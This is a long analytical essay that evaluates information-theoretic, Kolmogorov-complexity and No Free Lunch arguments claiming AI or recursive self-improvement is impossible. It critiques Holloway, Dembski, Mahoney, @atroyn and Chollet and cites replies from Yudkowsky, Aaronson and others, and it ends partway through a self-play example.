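Eric Holloway, who has a doctorate in engineering from Baylor, gave a short version of the argument in 2018 in Mind Matters' *Artificial intelligence is impossible*. He imagines a lecturer who takes the audience's money and spends the whole session flipping a coin and calling out the results. The audience gets a lot of surprisal, but nobody would call the lecture informative. Mutual information, he says, is closer to what people mean by the word. His example is a sign at a fork in the road. Before reading it, a walker doesn't know which branch leads home, and afterwards she does. His argument then runs as follows:

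1. By Leonid Levin's law of independence conservation, no combination of random and deterministic processing can increase mutual information.
2. Every AI system is equivalent to a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, and Turing machines work only by randomness and determinism.
3. Therefore no AI system can create mutual information.
4. Human minds can create it, as the designer of the road sign did.
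5. Therefore no computer program can reproduce human intelligence.

Levin's law is a theorem, so the argument depends on whether step 1 states it correctly and whether step 4 is true.

### What the two theorems cover

The simpler of the two relevant theorems is the data-processing inequality, the rule that kept the friend with the player's note from learning more than 2 bits about the prize. By this rule, I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y) if Z depends on X only through Y, even when coin flips helped to produce Z. The proof takes one line. The information that Y and Z together give about X is the same whichever of them we count first:

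I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

Here I(X;Z|Y) is the information Z adds about X once Y is known. The condition makes this term zero, and I(X;Y|Z) can't be negative, so I(X;Z) can't exceed I(X;Y). Processing data therefore cannot raise its mutual information with anything that is not an input to the processing.

A second observation breaks the condition. If the system first sees Y₁ and then Y₂, it has

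I(X;Y₁,Y₂) = I(X;Y₁) + I(X;Y₂|Y₁)

The last term is positive whenever the new observation reveals something about X that the old one didn't.

Levin (2013), in *Forbidden Information*, states a version for individual strings of symbols, with Kolmogorov complexity in place of averages. The mutual information of two strings a and b is the number of bits one saves by describing them together:

I(a:b) = K(a) + K(b) − K(a,b)

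For any program A, he has

I(A(a):b) ≤ I(a:b) + c

where c depends on the program A but not on a or b. He also covers random bits. The chance that they add k or more bits of information about b, beyond a similar constant, is at most 2⁻ᵏ. A program that flips coins therefore has less than one chance in a million of gaining 20 bits about a particular string by luck.

The constant c matters in practice because it reflects the complexity of A. A program with a street map in its code can answer questions about streets that its input never mentions. To apply Levin's law to a language model, we have to count the model's billions of parameters as part of the information it starts with.

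Holloway's step 1 omits the law's most important condition, that b is fixed in advance and the program gets no further access to it. Without that condition, step 3 is false. A program that draws a random million-bit number and saves it in two files creates a million bits of mutual information between the files.

### The road without a sign-maker

Holloway's example is a good test of the law. Suppose the walker stands at a junction of eight roads, each equally likely to lead home, so her uncertainty is 3 bits. She has several options.

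| What she does | Information gained about the way home |
|---|---|
| Thinks harder at the junction | 0 bits |
| Flips coins at the junction | 0 bits |
| Reads a sign put up by someone who knows the roads | 3 bits |
| Reads a sign put up by someone who guessed | 0 bits |
| Walks down one road after another until she knows which leads home | 3 bits |

The theorems predict the first two rows. In the last row, she learns as much as she would from a correct sign, though nobody has made one. If the first road is wrong, she gains log₂(8/7), or 0.19 bits. The second wrong road gives her 0.22 bits, and each further failure gives her more than the one before. If the first seven roads are all wrong, she has gained exactly 3 bits in total, and she knows that the eighth leads home without walking down it.

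A robot with wheels and a camera could learn the same thing by the same method. Its computer would be a Turing machine whose input depends on where the roads go. The robot could then paint a sign for the next traveller.

The sign-maker doesn't break the law either. He knew where the roads went because he had walked them, looked at a map or asked somebody. If he had never had any contact with the roads, directly or through others, his sign would be no better than the guess in the fourth row. By the data-processing inequality, the sign's mutual information with the roads can't exceed what its maker knew about them.

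Holloway could answer that the sign-maker contributes meaning, since the marks on the sign stand for places. People did invent writing, and a philosopher might doubt that a machine understands any of it. But that would be a different argument from the one he gives, because Levin's law is about mutual information, which measures only how strongly two things are correlated, not whether anyone understands them.

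### Dembski's oracle problem

In a 2024 essay, Dembski argues that AI systems have an "oracle problem". In computer science, an oracle is an external source of information that a program can consult, an idea Alan Turing introduced in his 1938 doctoral thesis. Dembski's example is an oracle that supplies tomorrow's price for a stock. He claims that large language models collapse unless they keep receiving information from outside, even after people have built them and trained them on enormous amounts of text. For these models, he says, "we are the oracles". He concludes that AGI is impossible, because an AGI would have to leave us behind and learn by itself.

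His mathematical reason is that neural networks work in spaces with a fixed, finite number of dimensions, while creativity, he says, always adds new ones. The networks' outputs are supposedly weighted averages of what is already there, and so drift towards "a point of mediocrity". His empirical reason is model collapse, the loss of variety in models trained repeatedly on their own output.

The mathematical reason doesn't work. Every photograph that a camera with a million grey pixels will ever take is a point in a space of a million dimensions, including photographs of things that don't exist yet. A finite number of dimensions therefore doesn't prevent novelty. Networks also apply non-linear functions between their layers, so their outputs aren't just averages of the training examples. The probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next words do form a convex set (one that contains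 every weighted average of its members), as Dembski says, but that doesn't make them converge on the middle, any more than a pool table's convex shape makes the balls gather at its centre.

The data-processing inequality would have given Dembski a better argument. A language model with no outside input can't work out who won yesterday's election, however long it reasons, unless its training data already determined the answer. If it trains a successor only on its own output, the successor won't know either. Dembski is right that such systems need outside information to learn more about the outside world.

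But neither the inequality nor Turing's concept of an oracle requires the outside source to be human. Consider a program that checks a rain gauge every morning. If wet and dry days are equally likely and independent of each other, after a year the program has 365 bits of information about the weather, none of which its designers knew. People made the gauge and decided to connect it, as Dembski could point out, but they didn't supply its readings.

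All these arguments against AI depend on the premise that a machine gets no new information after its designers' input, or gets it only from people. The premise is nearly true of a program trained only on its own writing, but false of one that runs experiments. The definition of a Turing machine allows experimental results as input.

In the January 2026 podcast, Dembski also challenged anyone who thinks language models are creative to ask one for a new theorem that would earn its author tenure, though he added that he was being a bit facetious. AI systems have since produced new proofs that proof-checking software accepts. But the challenge is a poor test of the conservation law, because a provable theorem follows from its axioms, and a very simple program that listed all valid proofs in order of length would eventually print a proof of it. The difficulty is finding the proof in a reasonable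 time, which neither theorem addresses.

### A regress of training rounds

*Model Collapse without Human Intelligence* is the most direct application of Dembski's search mathematics to AI. It was published in August 2026 on a York University site that seems to belong to Jonathan S. Ostroff, whom York lists as a professor emeritus of computer science specializing in formal methods for safety-critical systems. The post defines conservation of information as the principle that functional information stays stable or declines unless a conscious intelligence sustains it.

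It then tells a story that appears to come from Dembski's 2025 monograph. A treasure hunter has almost no chance of finding a treasure on a large island, so he goes to a mapmaker's offices to look for a map. Most of the maps are useless, and by the p/q bound, picking one at random and following it is no more likely to succeed than searching without one. So he asks a search company for directions to the right filing cabinet, but most of its directions are useless too. Adding more levels never removes the difficulty.

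The post treats rounds of AI training as further levels of this search. It argues that no matter how many training iterations there are, the functional information can't exceed the initial human input "unless a conscious agent intervenes".

This replaces one process with a quite different one. The hunter picks each map from a collection of maps that are, on average, no help. A round of training changes the existing model by a definite procedure, using some data, rather than picking a model from such a collection. If all the data come from the model itself, the data-processing inequality limits what the model can learn about the world, and no regress is needed. If some of the data depend on the world, the limit no longer holds, just as the hunter would improve his chances by walking around the island looking for disturbed soil.

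Dembski's latest formulation of the law has the same gap. In the January 2026 podcast he explained it with the inequality

P(E) ≥ P(E|A) × P(A)

where E is an unlikely event and A is an "amplifier" that makes it more likely. If E is a wet pavement and A is rain, then wet pavements are at least as probable as rain, because sprinklers also wet pavements. This is true of any two events. But if it rained every day, pavements would be wet every day and the inequality would read 1 ≥ 1. It can't tell us how probable the rain is. Applied to AI, it implies that if an effective training method is likely to arise, a capable system is likely too. To show that either one is improbable, Dembski would need evidence about how training actually works.

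Consciousness doesn't appear in the inequality or in the p/q bound, so the claim that a conscious agent must step in needs a separate argument. That claim also conflicts with the post's statement that the knowledge behind an AI system's success must come from its designers, its training data "or other external sources", which could include a rain gauge, which isn't conscious. The post recommends combining language models with programs such as the Lean proof checker, but adds that any intelligence this provides is inherited from the people who wrote the rules. Those people supplied the rules of logic, but not the verdict on each proof submitted later, and a learning system would use those verdicts.

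The post compares model collapse to the "error catastrophe" in research on the origin of life, in which copying errors build up until the original message is lost. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, since the information in Schneider's simulation of binding sites also decayed once selection was turned off. But selection that kept the half of the population with fewer mistakes was enough to maintain the information, without any of the simulated organisms being conscious.

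### Are human minds exempt?

If the conservation law applied equally to people and machines, it couldn't show that people can do something machines can't. Holloway, Dembski and the York post therefore all have to treat human minds as an exception, and they give several reasons for doing so.

Dembski argues in his essay that humans rely on oracles too. He thinks people are "conduits" for information from elsewhere, just as a radio plays a symphony it didn't compose. He adds that quantum indeterminacy, the fact that physics predicts only the probabilities of some events, can't rule out input from "transcendent sources". As evidence he quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who spent fifteen days on a problem, went on a geological excursion, and saw a crucial connection as he stepped onto an omnibus. Poincaré said that nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have prepared him for it.

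On another episode of ID the Future, Dembski gave a different reason. He defined an irreducible intelligence as one that creates information and doesn't need explaining as an improbable arrangement of matter, and he listed "God, ourselves, angels" as candidates. From a Judeo-Christian point of view, he said, God's mind is not an assemblage of particles, and if we are made in God's image, our minds aren't either. He thought almost any tradition that takes purpose seriously could accept this.

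These two reasons don't fit together well. If people are like radios, they receive information from outside, which the conservation law allows, so they aren't exempt from it. Machines might then receive information too, since quantum events occur in computer chips as well as in brains, and Dembski gives no reason why a transcendent source could use only brains. If people instead create information, as Holloway also believes, the radio is the wrong comparison.

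Poincaré's story supports neither view strongly. He had worked on the problem for two weeks, and people can't observe most of what happens in their own brains. His discovery was also a mathematical truth that followed from definitions he already had, so he needed no new information about the world to reach it.

The exemption is especially awkward for Holloway, because Levin himself doesn't grant it. The logician Kurt Gödel had hoped that mathematicians could keep recognising new axioms as evident, in a way that no machine could imitate, until they could answer every clearly posed yes-or-no question. Levin replies with what he calls the Independence Postulate. Let X be a sequence that an n-bit mathematical statement defines, and let Y be a sequence that somebody can locate in the physical world by following k bits of directions. Then

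I(X:Y) < k + n + c

for some small constant c. The postulate covers any sequence in the physical world, whether a computer or a person wrote it. Levin's example is the complete record of mathematical publications, which by this rule contains very little information about the infinite list of all true statements of arithmetic.

Levin doesn't claim to have proved the postulate. He argues that scientists explain complicated processes by reducing them to simpler ones, that the simpler ones are deterministic or random, and that neither kind can increase information about a fixed target. He accepts that an elementary, unexplainable source of information "cannot be ruled out", and compares his postulate to the impossibility of generating power from uniform heat. So Holloway can consistently cite Levin's theorem and reject the postulate, but the theorem gives him no reason to think that minds are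 an elementary source of information.

A simple experiment could test whether human minds can create mutual information in the sense that Levin's law rules out for machines. Someone flips a coin 100 times and seals the results in an envelope, and a volunteer who can't observe them writes down her guesses. If minds had this ability, some people should do reliably better than chance. Holloway presumably doesn't expect this, and his sign-maker did nothing like it. The law doesn't stop machines from having the abilities he has in mind, such as writing a useful sign.

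Salvo's *The Law of Conservation of Information* reports another reason, that intelligent agents are the only known source of information. This assumes that evolution can't produce information, which is the point in dispute. Genomes gain information about their environments through selection, as Marks himself agreed in his exchange with Schneider. The claim also gives no basis for distinguishing a person from a machine that learns by observing.

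Dembski also distinguishes organisms from machines. In a passage reprinted in Mind Matters' *William Dembski* (2024), he quotes the biochemist Michael Denton, who wrote that living things replicate themselves and that no machine can do so "even to the slightest degree". No machine builds a complete copy of its own body from raw materials as a bacterium does, but the programs in Avida do copy themselves. Levin's law applies to any computation, whether or not the system running it can reproduce.

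A more interesting argument is that people need far less data than machines to learn. In the Mind Matters interview *Bill Dembski*, released in 2025, Dembski calls AGI "unachievable" and notes that Tesla uses billions of video frames to teach its cars to drive, while people learn from far fewer examples. (The remarks on AI apparently date from Mind Matters' *Debunking the Hype of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024).) Large language models process hundreds of billions of words, and a child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of that. Dembski and his interviewer, the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor, connect this with Noam Chomsky's "poverty of the stimulus", the idea that what children hear is not enough to account for the language they end up speaking.

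People learn many things from much less data than current AI systems do. Chomsky concluded that children are born with part of what they need for language. By Dembski's own accounting, a child who gets more out of a few million words than the words contain must already have had the rest. The child and the language model would then differ in their starting information, and that difference wouldn't show that human minds create information from nothing.

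In Mind Matters' *The “superintelligent AI myth”* (2018), the software architect Brendan Dixon asked where such inborn abilities came from. He thinks chemistry can't explain language, and he leaves the origin of these abilities open. Biologists would look for the answer in the ancestors whose genomes the child inherited, and in the environments that determined which members of earlier generations had children.

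## Kolmogorov-complexity arguments that self-improving programs must stagnate

People with no connection to intelligent design have also argued that a program can't keep improving itself. They rely on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, and they don't treat human minds as an exception.

Matt Mahoney, a programmer known for his work on data compression, raised the argument in 2008 on the mailing list where he had asked for a working model of recursive self-improvement. He listed reasons for and against thinking that self-improvement is possible. One reason against was that a Turing machine can't output a machine of greater algorithmic (Kolmogorov) complexity. Another was that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent reliably "would already be that smart".

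### Mahoney's model

Three months later, Mahoney posted a draft paper that defined self-improvement formally. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, sets out the definitions:

- A goal is a rule that gives every possible output a score.
- A program has that goal if extra running time never lowers its score, and some longer running time always raises it.
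- Roughly, program Q improves on program P if both have the same goal and Q scores higher in the same time.
- P₁ is recursively self-improving if it can output a program P₂ that improves on it, P₂ can output a P₃ that improves on P₂, and so on forever.

A very simple program, which nobody would call intelligent, meets this definition. Suppose the goal is to print the largest possible number. The program multiplies its time limit by a constant and prints the result. To produce a successor, it outputs a copy of itself with the constant doubled, so each version scores twice as high as the one before, given enough time to print its answer. If the constant starts at 1, it reaches 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, after 1,000 rounds.

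Mahoney soon conceded, in an exchange quoted by another list member, Denis (2008), that his definition was too broad because it did not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from an ordinary program that would do better with more running time. He proposed adding a requirement that a self-improving system use no information that was unavailable at the start.

### Why complexity grows by only about log₂ n bits

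Mahoney proved that the complexity of the nth program in such a sequence grows no faster than the logarithm of n. Suppose P₁ receives no input and has no source of true randomness. Anyone who has P₁ and the number n can then reproduce Pₙ exactly, by running P₁, running the program it outputs, and continuing until the nth program appears. The instructions for doing this have a fixed length c, however large n is, so

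K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + c

The middle term is the number of bits needed to write n in binary. The formula leaves out the few extra bits that mark where the number ends. The proof also applies to a single program that never produces a successor, because the program and n determine the contents of its memory after n steps.

A program that produced a new version every second would need about three trillion years to reach version n = 10²⁰. By then its complexity would have risen by log₂ n, or about 66 bits, the equivalent of eight typed characters.

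Yampolskiy concludes from Mahoney's bound that a self-improving program could gain very little knowledge in practice. This follows only if "knowledge" means Kolmogorov complexity. The bound doesn't limit how fast the program's score can grow. In the number-printing example, the score rises by a factor of 10³⁰¹ in 1,000 rounds, while the complexity rises by only about 10 bits.

The mathematics here is sounder than in Dembski's law of complex specified information, whose proof worked only by changing the pattern partway through. The log n bound holds for every closed program without true randomness, and it requires no assumed probability distribution. The difficulty is inferring a limit on ability from a limit on complexity.

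### The argument on Twitter

The Twitter user @atroyn tried to make that connection. The thread, as quoted in *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, argues as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to make correct predictions about the world from the available information.
2. Every program that makes predictions has a Kolmogorov complexity.
3. A more intelligent program must be more complex than a less intelligent one, because the complexity of the first program was supposed to be the minimum for its level of intelligence.
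4. A self-improving program would have to output a more intelligent program, and therefore a more complex one.
5. No program can output a program more complex than itself, so recursive self-improvement is impossible.

Step 5 is nearly correct, since a program can exceed its own complexity only by the small amounts in the formula above. But to reach the conclusion that no improvement is possible, we also need to assume that:

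- more capable programs are always more complex;
- the first program is already the shortest one with its level of ability;
- running time doesn't matter;
- nothing comes in from outside.

### Are more capable programs more complex?

A commenter on the LessWrong post gives a counterexample. One program stores a hundred measurements of a ball thrown on the Moon and draws straight lines between them. Another stores the ball's starting position, its velocity and the strength of the Moon's gravity, and calculates a parabola. The second program predicts the ball's path better and is probably much shorter.

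The post itself points out that mistakes can make a program complex. A description of a reasoner that makes thousands of peculiar mistakes has to specify each one. The program for a nearly ideal reasoner might be quite short, because it needs only a good rule for updating its beliefs and a starting assumption, such as that simple explanations are more likely than complicated ones.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Complexity and Intelligence* describes a program that simulates an artificial biology in which 10⁴⁴ organisms (one estimate of how many creatures have ever lived on Earth) compete over many generations. The program then prints the highest-scoring organism. That organism might be very intricate, but its Kolmogorov complexity is no higher than that of the program, apart from a small constant, because anyone who has the code can run it and get the winner. Specifying any other organism by its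 serial number would add only about 146 bits.

He extends this by imagining a 400-bit program that simulates an entire universe, in which a civilisation arises, does science for trillions of years and spreads across galaxies. The whole civilisation has a complexity of about 400 bits. A single human brain has a far higher complexity, just as a planet has a higher complexity than the universe around it, but nobody would expect the brain to outthink the civilisation.

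Another commenter, partly defending @atroyn, cites a better argument for linking complexity to ability. In 2006, the computer scientist Shane Legg proved that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex. This is because, for any predictor, somebody can write a program that runs the predictor and always outputs the opposite of its prediction. The resulting sequence is only slightly more complex than the predictor, which gets every digit wrong.

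Legg's theorem implies that a closed program can never become a predictor that masters all sequences much more complex than itself. But those sequences include ones constructed to defeat that particular predictor, and a program can get much better at forecasting the weather without being able to predict them.

Complexity alone is also not enough to make a program capable. Yudkowsky's example is the halting problem, which is deciding whether a given program will ever stop. A program that solves it for all programs up to a certain size must be roughly that large itself. He argues that it does not follow that a program can solve more cases by becoming more complex, since adding random bits would also make it more complex. He would be astonished if a Turing machine with 500 internal states could solve the problem even for all machines with up to 50. Real programs may therefore be far enough below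 the limit set by their complexity to improve a great deal without becoming more complex.

He does accept one limit, that a mind without sensory input shouldn't be able to solve the Busy Beaver problem for 100 states. Solving it means finding the most that a Turing machine of that size can do before it stops, and the answers grow faster than any computable function as the number of states increases. But he doesn't think people will solve it either, even if their descendants have unlimited space and time.

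### Is the first program already the shortest?

Some commenters defended @atroyn by suggesting that the argument assumes the first program is the shortest one with its level of ability. In that case, they say, a better program must be longer.

This is a strange assumption to make about software. People, or AI systems they had built, would presumably write the first self-improving AI, and real code contains a lot that a shorter program could leave out. Nobody could confirm the assumption either, because no general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity.

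The conclusion also doesn't quite follow from the assumption. Suppose the shortest program that predicts correctly at least 70% of the time is 1,000 bits long. A program that is correct 80% of the time also meets that standard, so it can't be shorter than 1,000 bits. But it could be exactly 1,000 bits long, and a program can output another of the same complexity. To rule out improvement, @atroyn would have to assume that the first program is already the best of all the programs it could output, which would make the argument valid but circular.

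### Running time

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure how long a program takes to run. A short program could play perfect chess by trying every possible continuation, but it wouldn't make its first move in the lifetime of the universe. If it spent a week producing a successor that played very well in a few seconds per move, the successor would be an enormous improvement for anyone who wanted to play.

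One commenter on the post illustrated this with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learns Go by playing against itself. If a fixed formula produces the random numbers used in training, AlphaZero after one game and AlphaZero after 10²⁰ games have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity, because the code that generates them differs only in the few characters that give the number of games. But only the second can play Go well without more training. Calling the two equally capable because the first would eventually turn into the second defines ability in a way that ignores the effect of training.

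Mahoney's remark that the first agent "would already be that smart" has the same problem. Yudkowsky compares it to saying that Einstein's mother must have been "one heck of a physicist". She produced someone who discovered relativity, but most people would still distinguish her abilities from his.

Yampolskiy tries to turn the remark into a proof by contradiction. Suppose that a program R can't solve some problem. If R modifies its own code and then solves the problem, the modification was part of how R solved it, so R could solve the problem after all. Therefore R can never modify itself into something that solves the problem. The proof works only if "can solve" includes everything R might do after any amount of self-modification. By that definition, a newborn who will one day study algebra can already solve quadratic equations, so learning algebra doesn't count as becoming more capable.

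Denis told Mahoney that self-improvement should mean finding solutions that use less time and memory, which seems much closer to what engineers want. AI systems already help find such solutions. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) mentions FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which discover algorithms that feed back into the infrastructure for developing AI. A faster algorithm for the same calculation may be no more complex than the old one, so someone who measured progress by Kolmogorov complexity could miss the improvement.

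Time and memory are limited too, so a program can't keep getting faster forever. Yampolskiy gives the example of an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more the gains stop. They stop because this compiler has no further ways to speed up its code, not because of the log n bound.

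### The argument proves too much

Another commenter objected that anyone making this kind of argument should first show that it doesn't "prove too much". If nothing could produce something more capable than itself, unguided evolution couldn't have produced people, and a child couldn't learn as her brain grows. Mahoney himself estimated that about 10⁷ bits of genetic information produce a human brain that can learn 10⁹ bits, a hundred times as much. Dembski would welcome the conclusion about evolution, but Mahoney accepts that evolution produced the human brain.

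@atroyn could correctly reply that children and evolving populations receive information from their surroundings. An AI system can too, by reading documents, running the code it writes to see whether it works, or looking through a camera. The theorem only covers programs that do none of these things.

Mahoney's version doesn't imply that children can't learn, because he required self-improvement to use no outside information, which excludes evolution, human education and machine learning by definition. He thought that computer-aided design of faster computers, books on how to write books, and genetic engineering of humans for larger brains might qualify. The requirement also means his argument doesn't apply to an AI system that trains a successor on the results of experiments, because he wouldn't call that recursive self-improvement.

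The objection still has some force for systems that really are closed. Yudkowsky notes that our universe is closed, as far as anyone can tell, yet living things and minds developed in it from much simpler beginnings. Its parts get feedback although the whole is closed, as in the Go program that plays against itself. A program with enough memory could simulate both organisms and their environments, as Yudkowsky's tournament does.

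### The coin in the next room

If you flip a coin in the next room and tell no one the result, a closed program can't work it out, and neither can any successor it builds. This follows from the data-processing inequality. The commenter who made the AlphaZero comparison considers this the correct part of @atroyn's argument, but doesn't think that people who expect recursive self-improvement are overlooking it.

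Other facts are less like the coin, because a program might have all the information it needs to work them out and lack only the time. A protein's folded shape depends on its sequence and the laws of physics, so a closed program containing both could in principle calculate the shape, though measuring it in a laboratory may be quicker.

Mathematics is at the other extreme. Yudkowsky argues that a closed program with unlimited memory could write out every sensory experience it might have, along with its own reaction to each, so a proof written in the sky wouldn't teach it anything it couldn't have found without any sensory input. He also considers a light in the sky that flashes the answers to the halting problem. The program could learn from the light only if its designers had built it to trust the light and the light happened to be right. This argument is about what is possible in principle,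 so a hint might still greatly help a real program with limited computing resources.

A closed program therefore has a limit on what it can work out about the world, but it may start far below that limit. It can draw new conclusions, run faster, and run a million copies of itself. The copies add about 20 bits to the description of the whole system but let it do far more work. An open program can do all of this and also raise the limit by reading or experimenting.

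### Yampolskiy's other limits

Yampolskiy surveys many other possible obstacles to self-improvement, some of them stronger than the complexity argument. No computer can exceed the physical limits on speed, memory and energy use. Some problems have no algorithmic solution, and others have a best possible solution. In checkers, for example, a computer search has already worked out perfect play.

Yampolskiy also discusses the difficulty of recognising an improvement. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial property, such as being very intelligent. He notes that this matters less for programs designed for a purpose. But a self-improving system would still have to compare, say, a version better at chess with one better at poker, and might have to test for intelligence above its own level. I expect outside feedback to help a great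 deal, since a chess program doesn't need to be stronger than its successor to determine which of them won.

Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true. A program that accepts a successor only after proving that the successor's reasoning is sound may therefore be unable to approve one that reasons by the same rules. This is a serious obstacle to a mathematical guarantee across many generations, but a program that accepts successors based on test results doesn't need such a proof.

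Another worry, raised by Yampolskiy, is that a system may be too complex to understand itself, because it would need all its memory to model itself and would have none left to record the result. This would be a problem for a complete simulation, but a program can store and print its own source code without infinite regress, and a programmer can speed up one part of a large system without keeping the rest in mind. He also worries about bugs that do no immediate harm and build up over the generations, much as mutations do. Testing would catch some of them, though perhaps not those that affect the tests.

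His survey also compares self-improvement to a perpetual motion machine, on the grounds that intelligence is a resource that, like energy, can't be created from nothing. Dembski similarly compares his law with the second law of thermodynamics. Physicists have measured energy and found that it is conserved, but no one has shown the same for intelligence. A closed program that improves also uses computing time, so it isn't improving from nothing.

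Yampolskiy doesn't think these arguments settle the question. He expects that upper limits exist but thinks current systems are probably very far from them, so a program that eventually stopped improving could still look superintelligent to us.

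## Search-space arguments against general and self-improving intelligence

Kolmogorov complexity limits only programs that receive no outside input. Other critics make an argument that would also apply to systems that do: a space such as all possible problems, or all the situations that could arise in a conversation, is so large that no system could handle enough of it to count as generally intelligent.

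### Chollet's use of the No Free Lunch theorem

In 2017 François Chollet, the software engineer who created the deep-learning library Keras, published an essay against I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. It soon found readers on the intelligent-design side, and Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* (2018) reprints long passages. The part that resembles Dembski's argument is short:

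1. By the No Free Lunch theorem, no problem-solving algorithm outperforms random chance across all possible problems.
2. If intelligence is a problem-solving algorithm, it makes sense only in relation to a specific problem, so there is no "general" intelligence.
3. An agent's intelligence therefore depends on its body, upbringing and environment, and nobody can raise it arbitrarily by improving the brain alone.

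Chollet compares trying to raise intelligence by improving only the brain to trying to raise a factory's output by speeding up only its conveyor belt. If he is right, an AI that rewrites its own code will soon gain nothing from doing so.

Step 1 is true, but step 2 doesn't follow from it. Nearly all "possible problems" have no pattern, and a system could do badly on every one of those and still be good at everything anyone will ever ask of it.

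The neuroscientist Erik Hoel drew a similar conclusion in 2017. Scaruffi, in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, quotes him as writing that "Superintelligence is a free lunch, and there are no free lunches". Hoel argued that a mutation which suits an organism to one environment makes it less fit in others. Such trade-offs occur in biology, but the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't imply them, because losses on problems that never arise could entirely offset a mind's gains on real ones.

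### What a general learner gives up

Yudkowsky answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.) His main point is that we live in a structured, "low-entropy" universe, where the future resembles the past in ways that a short description can capture. He illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession, a way of predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next flip a probability of heads of

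(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, for example, the rule gives tails a probability of 1/6. It starts by giving heads and tails equal probability, but its predictions adjust quickly if the coin favours one side. Someone who thinks all sequences of flips are equally likely still gives tails a 50% chance after a thousand heads in a row.

Over 1,000 flips, the person who considers all sequences equally likely always has a total surprisal of 1,000 bits. Someone using Laplace's rule has a total of only about 10 bits if every flip comes up heads, and about 1,005 if exactly half do. Laplace's rule does worse than constant 50-50 guessing on about 99% of all possible sequences, namely those with between 460 and 540 heads, but never by more than 5 bits. On the remaining 1%, it can do better by up to 990 bits. Yudkowsky concedes that this may not be a free lunch, but calls it "not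 all that expensive".

He uses such examples to explain what "more general" could mean. A rule that always predicts heads with 73% probability works for one coin. Laplace's rule works for any biased coin, but it can't detect that a sequence such as HTTHTTHTT repeats, which a person notices immediately. The most general example is Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that no computer could run, which considers every computable pattern and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each method handles more of the environments that the real world might contain than the previous one does. Similarly, people can work on the Moon, where none of their ancestors lived, because the regularities of physics hold there too.

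This reply also rests on an assumption about the world. Wolpert makes this point about researchers who claim to refute the No Free Lunch theorem with Kolmogorov-style mathematics. He says they have assumed that patterns with short programs are more likely, which is consistent with the theorem. But Chollet can hardly reject the assumption, because he argues from the record of past human brains to what future minds can do. If all possible worlds were equally likely, he could infer nothing about the future from that record.

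In *Quickies*, a December 2017 blog post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the theorem as a trivial statement about random problems and wrote that citing it to establish anything useful about the limits of AI "is not a promising sign". He found some valuable criticisms in Chollet's essay but nothing close to a proof of impossibility, and he thought Chollet's certainty was as unwarranted as the futurist Ray Kurzweil's near-certainty on the other side. Aaronson called the essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, but the title of a copy posted by the Lifeboat Foundation has "implausibility" instead, a claim that is easier to defend.

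### The parts of Chollet's case that don't need the theorem

Most of Chollet's essay, *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, does not depend on the theorem. He argues, for example, that none of the billions of people who have lived has designed an intelligence greater than their own. He thinks civilisation as a whole may eventually do so, but that a single AI, like a single person, could not do it alone. A commenter in a forum thread about the essay objects that the same reasoning would imply that no unsolved problem will ever be solved. Yudkowsky offers Go as a counterexample. No individual could have reinvented all of Go strategy and then beaten the best professionals, but AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no human games, did so after three days of playing against itself.

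Chollet also points out that people with an IQ of 170 don't seem to achieve more than people with an IQ of 130, and concludes that raw intelligence matters less than circumstances. This may be true of people, but they all have brains of roughly the same size and design. Yudkowsky objects that the same argument would show that humans can't do much more than chimpanzees, since even the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets.

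A third argument is that intelligence depends on a body and surroundings. Chollet doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days, and notes that children who grow up without human contact don't learn to speak. Yudkowsky accepts that any learner needs some experience, but argues that we can't infer from this how much it needs. An AI might take three days or thirty years to master an octopus's body.

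Chollet's strongest argument is about bottlenecks. When one part of a system improves itself, he says, other parts start to hold it back, which is why science progresses at a steady pace even though scientists keep building better tools. He thinks physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half-century. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science but blames human bureaucracy, and he cites the exponential growth of the world economy as evidence that people often get around bottlenecks. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, by contrast, thinks science has been accelerating, because scientists use its results to make further progress, as when physicists run computer simulations. He adds that simulating a large population of average humans at high speed would also accelerate discovery.

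This disagreement will be hard to settle because whether science has sped up depends on how one measures it. But even Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but could run experiments only on computers, progress might speed up by a factor of just 50. Bottlenecks of that size would slow an intelligence explosion without ruling it out. The commenter who rejected the rest of the essay considered the bottleneck argument its only valid one, and traced it to the economist Robin Hanson.

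### Free lunches in self-play

The No Free Lunch theorem doesn't hold for every method of training. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005), Wolpert and Macready studied self-play, in which players train against each other to produce a champion, who then faces an outside opponent. They showed that some self-play methods are better than others even on a uniform average over all possible games.

The original theorem measures a search only by the scores it has already seen. A champion may also face replies that never came up in training. Wolpert and Macready therefore score a strategy x by its worst result against any reply y:

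g(x) = min_y f(x, y)

Here f(x, y) is the payoff when the champion plays x and the opponent replies with y.

In their smallest example, the player has two strategies and the opponent has two replies to each. Each of these four combinations has a payoff of either ½ or 1, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible games. Suppose the player can try two of the four combinations before choosing a champion. The table gives the champion's worst-case payoff, averaged over all 16 games.

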